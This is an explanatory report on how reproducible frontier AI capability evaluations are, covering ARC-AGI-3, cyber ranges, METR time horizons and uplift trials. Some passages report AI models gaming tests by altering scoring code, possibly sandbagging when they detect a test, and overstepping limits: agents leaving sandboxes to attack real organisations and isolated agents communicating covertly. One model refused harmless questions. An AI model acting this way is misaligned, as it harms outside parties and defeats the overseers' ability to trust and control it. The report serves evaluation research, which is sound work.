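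Simple question-and-answer tests can be unstable too. Li, Fan and Zhuang (*SafetyRepro*, May 2026) gave three small open models five tests of truthfulness, social bias, toxicity and needless refusal. They varied the prompt, the randomness of the answers, the number of worked examples and the scoring method, covering 612 combinations of model, test and settings. Changing the settings produced all six possible rankings of the three models on the refusal test. On the truthfulness test, 23 of the 48 combinations of settings reversed the majority verdict on which of two models was better. Some of these reversals came from switching between two scoring methods that measure somewhat different things, but with a single method the share was still 36%. The models were small enough to run on consumer hardware, and larger models' scores may be steadier.

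### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, designed a plain set-up that is the same for every model. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI looked at the model's attempts and found two causes in the software. The standard set-up discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a test on the public games in which the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

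This is *under-elicitation*: the test underestimated the model because the testers' set-up held it back. OpenAI has an obvious interest in high scores, but ARC Prize later measured a large gap itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next major model, released in September, on the standard set-up and on one adapted to the provider's own features:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard set-up | Score, adapted set-up | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
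|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points with the standard set-up but hardly affected it with the adapted one. With the standard set-up, the model even did better with no reasoning than with a little. The adapted set-up was cheaper at every level of reasoning effort, so its higher scores did not come from a bigger budget.

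The gap between the adapted and standard set-ups persisted in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted set-up, a result that ARC Prize's *Results* list under "GPT-6.2". With the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

Both scores are correct. The standard score shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapted score shows what GPT-6 Astra can do with features that its developer offers to customers. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's adapted score of 99.9% would suggest a rise of 92 points in two months, but the rise on the standard set-up was 55 points. The higher score is the relevant one for ruling out a dangerous ability, unless the developer can show that attackers could not get the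 set-up that produced it.

### Best performance and consistent performance

A model that can do something may not do it every time. Suppose it answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Its score for a single try is 83%. If a tester picks four of the six runs at random, at least one is certain to be correct, so the model's score for succeeding at least once in four tries is 100%. The chance that all four are correct is one in three.

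Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this difference for 18 models. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the objects in a picture, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all sixteen answers right when a tester draws four of its six runs for each question in a group.

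The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every group they were certain to get at least one of the sixteen right. They averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

Small differences between models on a single try became large ones on the strict score. GPT-6.2 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on the first and 29.4 on the second. Some of the gap widened because small error rates add up over sixteen answers. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused in 1.6% of its runs, even though the questions were harmless, and this alone lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

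The questions are not representative of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that some model had got wrong. The distinction between a model's best performance and its consistency is still useful for judging danger, since a single average describes neither well. A person who can easily try again, and can tell when an answer works, benefits from the model's best performance. Consistency matters more when a mistake has serious consequences or is hard to notice, or when an AI system has to complete a long series of steps on its own.

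### What a threshold has to state

A threshold such as "80% on this test" is therefore incomplete, because GPT-6.2 Astra would be above it on ARC-AGI-3 with one set-up and below it with the other. The threshold also has to include the scaffold and settings, or at least how much effort testers must put into finding good ones.

It also has to state the computing budget, meaning how long the model may reason and how much text it may produce. With the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra would have passed a 50% threshold at high reasoning effort and failed it at medium. In Kelly and colleagues' test, the budget mainly affected consistency. Moving from low to high effort raised the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 63.1% to 80.5%, while its chance of getting at least one correct answer per group stayed close to 100%.

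The number of attempts can also decide the outcome. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, scored 68.7% on a single try at Kelly and colleagues' questions. It scored 83.6% if one success in four tries was enough, and 52.6% if all four had to succeed. Whether this model crosses an 80% threshold therefore depends on how many tries it gets and how many must succeed.

Developers should fix these conditions before they see the results. Li and colleagues point out that disclosing them is not enough, because whoever chooses them can still choose favourable ones. But a fixed set-up eventually becomes outdated. Reporting two scores, one from a fixed set-up and one from the testers' best effort, would deal with both problems but require more testing. ARC Prize now reports its standard and adapted results side by side.

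### Joint tests by government institutes

NAAIMES, the international network of government testing bodies, has run three joint exercises since November 2024. Singapore's AI Safety Institute reported that the main lesson of the first was that small differences in method can greatly affect results. NIST lists three examples of such differences: the benchmark implementation, the model version, and how far the team has compressed the model's numbers to save memory.

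The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools over many steps. It included one of the few repeat experiments in a dangerous domain. Teams from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, which they called E and F, on two collections of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench. They began with a common set-up of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. Each team then varied different conditions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, give the results:

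| Condition | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | The largest effect: Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench, and Model F in 57% and 8% |
| Token limit of 5 million instead of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| More attempts per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off |
| More randomness in the model's output | Lower success for one model, little change for the other |
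| Different prompt | No significant effect overall, though one prompt cut Model F's success on Intercode from 57% to 51% |
| Removing one tool | No significant effect overall; the models found workarounds but used far more tokens |

Results for the two models were similar on the token limit, the prompt and the tools, but differed on randomness. The official accounts disagree about which model was sensitive to randomness. The full report names Model E, while *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, names Model F.

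Results on single tasks again varied between attempts, even though the averages were stable. Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so on 39. A team that ran each task once could easily have concluded that a model lacked a skill it had.

The findings about settings may not hold for stronger models. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly helped because it used the extra tokens unproductively. UK AISI warns that a more capable model might use them well, so with a low limit the test would understate its ability. Bugs in the test computers may also have lowered the scores, since the models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

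The other half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Human reviewers disagreed with one AI grader's verdicts about 23% of the time and with another's about 28%. In most languages, the AI graders were more lenient than the human reviewers. The institutes concluded that AI graders cannot yet reliably replace human ones for this kind of test. They also recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly because models may perform differently when they recognise a test.

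The institutes divided the cyber conditions among themselves, so their results are better evidence of the effect of each setting than of how closely two institutes would agree on the same model.

### Shared test software

Common software removes some of the differences between teams, because a second team can rerun the same test file instead of rebuilding the test from a written description. The best-known example among government testers is Inspect, which UK AISI released as open source in May 2024. Testers use it to define tests with several steps, run them on different models and score the results. It also keeps detailed logs, which help teams find where two runs diverged. A companion collection contains more than 200 ready-made tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect, and that Apollo Research dropped its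 in-house system after a three-month trial.

Inspect includes secure sandboxes for running agents, but testing at scale also requires the computing power to host large models and a way to manage access to commercial ones. Every serious testing team has had to build this infrastructure from scratch, so the institute now publishes guidance and some code for it. Teams that use Inspect can still choose different prompts, scaffolds, token limits and graders, and these choices caused most of the variation above.

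Tests with the same name can also differ from one package to another. Li and colleagues ran one model through Inspect and two other widely used packages with nominally identical settings. The scores differed by up to 21.7 points on a truthfulness test and 22.7 points on a test of social bias. One package compared the probabilities the model assigned to each full answer, while Inspect compared the probabilities it assigned to the letters A to D. Each package also drew its own 300 questions, and Li and colleagues could not work out how much each difference contributed. They used a version of Inspect from August 2024, so the gaps may have changed since.

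## Automated tests in biology, cyber and AI research

Common software lets two teams run the same test, but biology and hacking tests still measure results in different units. In biology, evaluators usually report the share of questions a model answers correctly. In cyber, they report how many challenges it solves or how often it breaks into a simulated network. In AI research, the best-known measure is the number of hours of skilled human work that a model can replace. Anyone who wants one threshold policy for all three fields has to decide what result is too high on each measure.

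In automated tests, software runs the model and marks the result. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the UK's AISI in October 2024, put such tests in the first of three tiers. An automated round took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results were worrying or surprising, AISI moved on to tailored prompting and some probing by experts. Large jumps in ability called for full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with people, which could take several weeks. AISI advised against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. It also did not know how well the results of a less intensive tier predict those of a more intensive one. This is a safety concern because if the first tier misses a dangerous capability, nobody runs the other two.

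### Biology and chemistry: questions with expert answers

A biology or chemistry test is usually a set of questions about practical problems. If the questions are multiple-choice, software can mark them without any judgement. Open-ended questions show more of what a model knows, but experts have to write each one to have a clear right answer, with a marking guide that lists what a good answer must contain. AISI has a language model mark answers using this guide and checks its marks against human experts' scores, a step that the international joint tests showed is needed.

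The best-known test with an expert baseline is the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting, Medeiros and colleagues introduced in April 2025. It has 322 questions, many with images, on practical laboratory work in virology. Each question comes with several statements, and the model gets a mark only if it picks out all the correct ones and none of the others. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the launch, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts on the questions each had answered.

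With 322 questions, the standard error of o3's score is about 2.8 points, so chance in the choice of questions does not explain a lead of more than 20 points. The expert average of about a fifth understates what virologists know, because all-or-nothing marking gives zero to someone who judges four statements correctly and a fifth one wrongly. The baseline is useful mainly for comparison with a model marked under the same rule.

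A developer could no longer use the test to argue that a model was safe because it knew less than an expert, although the test was not saturated in the usual sense, since scores could still rise well above 43.8%. There is no human reference point above the expert level, so it would be hard to tell how much more dangerous a model had become if its score rose from 45% to 60%. By the end of 2026, o3 is also several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to what current models know.

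A high score shows that a model can give good written advice. The person receiving it still has to get materials, carry out the work and notice when something has gone wrong, so researchers also run trials with human participants. Testing directly for the ability to cause mass harm would be dangerous, so AISI uses harmless stand-in tasks and needs evidence from specialists that these are good substitutes. If the feared attacker is a beginner, the prompts should sound like a beginner's, and AISI suggests taking them from recorded conversations with such users.

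Biology tests have also begun to include longer tasks. In October 2026, AISI reported an experiment on whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. This matters for safeguards because restricting access to a dangerous tool achieves little if an agent can reconstruct it from the paper. The experiment is more like a software test than a virology exam, and its results would not fit on the same scale as the percentage of questions answered correctly.

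### Cyber: from puzzles to whole networks

The basic cyber test is the capture-the-flag challenge. The testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. Marking is simple because the model either submits the right text or does not. Human hackers compete in the same kind of event, so evaluators can compare a model's results with theirs. In one of the hardest competitions of 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished 25th, ahead of 93% of the human competitors.

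By spring 2026, the leading models were solving most of AISI's expert-level challenges. According to gentic.news, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 52.4%. The 2.8-point gap between the top two is too small to rank them on a test set of typical size.

Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* why the institute moved from adapting public challenges to building its own *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks. The public challenges were unrealistic, not complex enough for advanced systems, and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders use. A range can contain several operating systems, a realistic network layout and defensive tools. An attacker has to get through it in stages, each depending on the one before.

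The stages let evaluators score partial progress. AISI's range The Last Ones, which imitates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, has 32 steps. Evaluators can count full completions or record how many steps a model completes before it stops. Step counts can show improvement even when no model finishes. When AISI compared several generations of models on this range with the same computing budget, the average rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

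However, one step may take an expert minutes and the next may take hours, so a model that goes from 10 steps to 12 could have improved more than one that goes from 2 to 8. If a model fails at a hard early step, the test also doesn't show whether it could have completed later ones. Evaluators can avoid this by starting the model at later stages, but they then face the difficulties with milestone tests that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues described.

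In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. A later version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and solved a second range, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With only ten runs, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for three successes and 31% to 83% for six, so the change from three to six could be chance. Press accounts also disagree on GPT-5.5's result, with one reporting two successes and another three.

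AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*). AISI wanted to test whether models could find and exploit a route by themselves in a network whose design had been through a security review (AISI, 2026, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*). The security firm SpecterOps helped to build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

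GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs show that the model can solve the range, but its exact success rate remains uncertain, since the Wilson interval goes down to 76%. Reports of this kind should make clear why any run did not finish, because a run that stopped when a server crashed is no evidence about the model, while one that used up its budget is a failure.

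Zero Energy was therefore saturated the first time AISI used it on these two models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Success rates no longer distinguish the two models, but time and cost still do. According to Constantin, the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures may be more useful for a threshold than success rates, because many more people can afford an attack that costs $168 than one that costs $1 million.

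The result has limits as a measure of real attacks. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the scores do not show what the public could do with the released product. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the simulated network and that an error in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing defenders matter more for a risk estimate than the head start, because an alert defender would have many chances over 15 hours to notice an intruder and shut it out.

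Private testers use other scales. Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, ran GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on three collections of tests. FrontierCyber sets goals on real software and hardware, CyScenarioBench requires a whole attack from planning to recovery from mistakes, and the Atomic Challenges cover narrower skills. The table puts results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* beside those from AISI's ranges:

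| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs (Claude Mythos Preview) | 6 of 10 (newer version of the same model) |
| Cooling Tower | No model had solved it | 3 of 10 (newer version of Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Zero Energy | No successes (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 12 of 12 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 63% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 30% (GPT-6 Astra) |
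| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 39% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | None solved (GPT-5.6 Sol) | None solved (GPT-6 Astra) |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 59% (GPT-6 Astra) |

GPT-6 Astra saturated AISI's hardest range but solved none of Irregular's Elite challenges. Both results are plausible, because breaking into a well-run company network and finding new flaws in particular products are different skills. A rule that required only "the hardest cyber test" would produce opposite results depending on whose test the developer used.

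The difficulty labels make sense to human experts but evidently do not rank the challenges by how hard they are for a model. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once, but this figure measures best performance and cannot be compared with an average success rate.

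The computing budget can also affect results, though it hardly mattered for the two open models in the joint exercise. AISI has since found that raising the budget changes agents' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the leading models appear to improve. A fixed budget limits the newest models most, so it makes progress look slower than it is.

### AI research: tasks timed against people

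AI research tasks, unlike capture-the-flag exercises in cyber, can't simply be marked as solved or unsolved. A research engineer might spend a day making a training program run faster, and the result could be anything from useless to excellent. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, each with a numerical score. A model that returns the starting code gets 0, and one that matches an expert's reference solution gets 1. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each, which gave the test an unusually solid baseline.

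At launch, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts when both had two hours per problem. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents would therefore have crossed a threshold of "as good as a human expert" at two hours but not at 32.

METR's *time horizon* turns this dependence on time into the measure itself. It replaces the fixed task levels of METR's 2024 protocol with a fitted curve. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the data, which come from RE-Bench and two other collections: HCAST, made up mostly of longer software tasks, and SWAA, made up of very short ones. The calculation has four steps:

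1. People with the relevant skills do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The evaluators run the model about eight times on each task.
3. METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* to the results. It gives the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β). The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

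A 12-hour horizon therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, or that it is reliable on all shorter tasks. The same curve also gives horizons for other success rates. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, about 12. Cotra (2026) had forecast a median of 24 hours for the end of the year but by early March thought this was much too conservative, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because its 95% confidence interval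 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because the curve crosses 50% near the top of the scale, where METR has few tasks. For a model with a half-hour horizon, METR has many tasks on both sides of the crossing, so the mix of successes and failures locates it precisely. A model that succeeds at nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. In January 2026 METR enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but these long tasks are still only about one in seven. They are also expensive to time, so more of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

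The upper limit of 66 hours is much further from 12 hours than the lower limit is, even in proportion. Successes on the existing tasks rule out a very short horizon, but little evidence rules out a very long one. The test could not have shown whether Opus 4.6 was above or below a threshold set at one eight-hour working day or at a forty-hour week.

By February, METR considered even the enlarged collection nearly saturated. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* labels measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum value, but the available tasks limit how long a horizon can be measured reliably.

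Near that ceiling, a model's score starts to depend as much on the method of analysis as on the model itself. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Without any new test runs, the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If a developer's threshold had been close to its model's score, the correction alone could have changed whether the model crossed it.

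The human times are another weak point, since METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR averages the times of only the people who succeeded, which makes a task look easier than it is if many others gave up on it. Taking the failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The source is a pseudonymous forum post, but its code is public and the pattern is what one would expect, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. Such errors matter more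 for risk thresholds, which depend on the length of the horizon, than for forecasts of how fast it grows.

METR conceded in 2024 that it had not verified human working time as a scale of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026) examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using 228 tasks and 26 models, without assuming that difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but the relationship is close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 2024 protocol had aimed for evenly spaced levels, but on this evidence human working time does not provide them over the whole range.

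In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. It judged the model a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, whose outcomes software can check. Lacking better measures, METR relied mainly on one task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on what Anthropic had told it in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It thought the model was unlikely to fully automate AI research, but said it was uncertain.

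This is a reasonable judgement by experienced people, but a second team could not reproduce it by running code. METR drafted the text, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off. METR refers readers to a separate assessment for its fuller view, which uses much more internal information from Anthropic. Evidence in this domain is shifting from public tests towards records that only the developer holds.

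### Leaked questions and cheating

Both problems can make a model look more capable than it is. *Leakage*, also called contamination, happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and players of public hacking puzzles often post their solutions online. A model trained on a solution may repeat it without having the skill. Evaluators can cause a milder version of this problem if they improve their prompts on the same tasks they later use for the test, which makes the score too high. AISI therefore keeps separate tasks for improving prompts and for testing.

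Evaluators can check for leakage by rebuilding a test with material from after the model's training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that used flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 61-point drop suggests leakage, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and nobody can tell without a baseline from people or older models on both versions. Updating the test also makes standardisation harder, because 39% on this quarter's flaws and 39% on next quarter's are results from two different tests.

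*Cheating* is when a model gets the marks during a test without doing the task as intended, for example by changing the program that measures its result. METR reported in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench tasks and in fewer than 1% on HCAST. METR suggested that cheating was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see exactly how the scoring worked. By July 2026, AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

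When a model takes a shortcut instead of solving the task honestly, evaluators have to decide how to score the run, and each choice biases the result. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, while counting it as a failure may understate it, since the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had not been there. Excluding the run skews the sample, because models probably cheat more on tasks they find hard. Two laboratories with the same transcripts could therefore publish different scores, so a standard has to specify the scoring rule.

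In cyber tests, cheating can also demonstrate skill. An agent that gets the flag by breaking into the scoring system has failed the intended challenge, but it has shown that it can break into a system. Dismissing that run as invalid would discard evidence relevant to a threshold on hacking ability. It makes more sense to record the run separately, which requires someone to read what the agent did. AISI has released tools for this, including Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide which parts to examine closely.

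Models may also detect that they are being tested. In an April 2026 experiment, AISI put an open-source agent in a closed-off environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model could use such clues to underperform deliberately, which would make its score too low, whereas leakage and cheating make scores too high.

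### Why one standard does not fit all three

| | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of score | Share of questions answered correctly | Share of challenges solved, steps completed, or full break-ins out of a number of runs | Score relative to a reference solution, or hours of human work |
| Source of the right answer | Experts' agreed answers and marking guides | A flag or a completed break-in that software can check | The measured performance of the model's code |
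| Human baselines | Available for questions, from a small pool of specialists | Good for puzzles, thanks to competitions; scarcer for whole networks | Good up to about a working day; often estimates beyond that |
| Distance from real harm | Large: advice on paper still has to become laboratory work | Small for the attack itself; larger once defenders respond | Tasks resemble the real work, but any harm comes later, through the systems it produces |
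| What testers can safely publish | Format and overall scores, but not the questions | Format, scores and general design, but not unpatched flaws or working attacks | Most tasks, though publishing them risks leakage |

The differences in the row on right answers affect how far anyone should trust a high score. If software confirms that a model took over a simulated network, the result is hard to dispute. A virology score depends on answers that specialists have agreed on, which can be wrong or out of date. In AI research, software can confirm that a program runs faster, but it cannot determine whether a research idea was worth pursuing, so the tests cover the part of the job that is easiest to check.

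Secrecy is the greatest obstacle to reproducibility. The biology questions closest to real harm should not be published, so few other teams can rerun the tests that use them. Trusted institutes can share these tests among themselves, but everyone else has to trust the score and the prompts and marking behind it. In AI research, testers keep tasks secret mainly to prevent leakage, so they can keep some private and release the rest.

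The nearest thing to a shared unit is the time horizon, which AISI also applies to cyber tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon of leading models had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. But the February figure is for an 80% success rate with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while METR's headline figure is for a 50% success rate on a different set of tasks, so the two organisations' horizons are not directly comparable. The unit also works less well in biology, because much of the human time is spent waiting for cells to grow and the hard part may be a manual skill that text-based tests can't measure.

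Even with a common unit, equal scores would not mean equal danger. A model that can do a day's work in AI engineering is useful, but one that can do a day of an expert attacker's work against a power company is a serious threat.

### How the 2026 incidents changed testing

AISI tests models with an attacker's tools and without safeguards. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes one such evaluation, which compared an existing cyber range with a new one using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents left the simulated network and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. On 28 July, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

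The institute catalogued 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because one agent left material online that later agents found and used, so these figures should not be read as rates of 21% and 3%. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The design of the test contributed to this behaviour. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, but had not told them to stay away from real targets, since such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, an error in the task description led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This only partly explains the behaviour, because in other runs agents had what they needed for the intended solution and still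 went outside it.

AISI's case was one of several. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation* of August 2026 found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined in. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. Besides the harm to outsiders, the communication undermines the error bars on a score, because runs whose agents share information are not independent and so count as fewer runs.

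AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. One drawback was that the pause was in force when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

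The changes also make new scores harder to compare with old ones, and they can raise or lower scores. An agent that can no longer download a tool may fail a task it would have completed in June. Monitoring that blocks an action can end a run that would previously have succeeded. On the other hand, AISI now checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should raise scores by removing tasks that errors had made impossible. A model that scores five points lower in November than its predecessor did in June may be weaker, or may have had less internet access.

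Some older scores may also be wrong. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time. If an agent reached its goal by a route outside the task, the published success rate overstated the intended skill and set too high a baseline for later models.

The usual remedy in measurement is to run an old model again under the new conditions. AISI did something like this on Zero Energy, where it tested GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the two newer models. The contrast between no successes and a perfect record therefore comes from the same network. That makes it a far better guide to progress than the contrast with April's result on The Last Ones, which involves a different model, network and rules. Here the harder network makes it safer to conclude that models have improved, because the newer models did more against stronger defences. If the scores had fallen, nobody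 could have said why without a rerun. Reruns take time and money, and they are possible only while the developer keeps the old model available with its safeguards off.

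## Controlled trials with human participants

A capability threshold for biological weapons usually concerns whether a model can significantly help a person, such as someone with basic technical training. Automated tests measure the model alone. In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign some participants to use a model and others to use ordinary tools, usually a search engine, and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so if the group with the model does better by more than chance would explain, the model is the likely cause.

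If 30% of people using a model succeeded at a task, the result would be hard to interpret without a comparison group, because 28% might have succeeded with a web search. Anthropic therefore compares its models with the internet, the most easily accessible alternative. A trial's results also depend on whether people ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and manage to act on good ones, and a question set does not measure these skills.

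Few developers have run controlled trials with human participants. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, lists only Anthropic as having run one.

### Two trials from 2024

RAND, a US research institute, had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others also with a language model from the summer of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 15 teams and that the viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one observed would still have appeared about 64% of the time. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The participants also used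 public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

OpenAI's trial, published in January 2024, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Those in the model group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. The students used the standard version, while the experts used a research version that answered without refusals. The model raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Both trials are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much. Removing refusals, as OpenAI did for its experts, has since become common practice.

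### The ratio of uplift

Anthropic's 2025 model report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial with a numerical pass mark. Groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed marking guide.

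| Group | Average score | Score divided by the control group's |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
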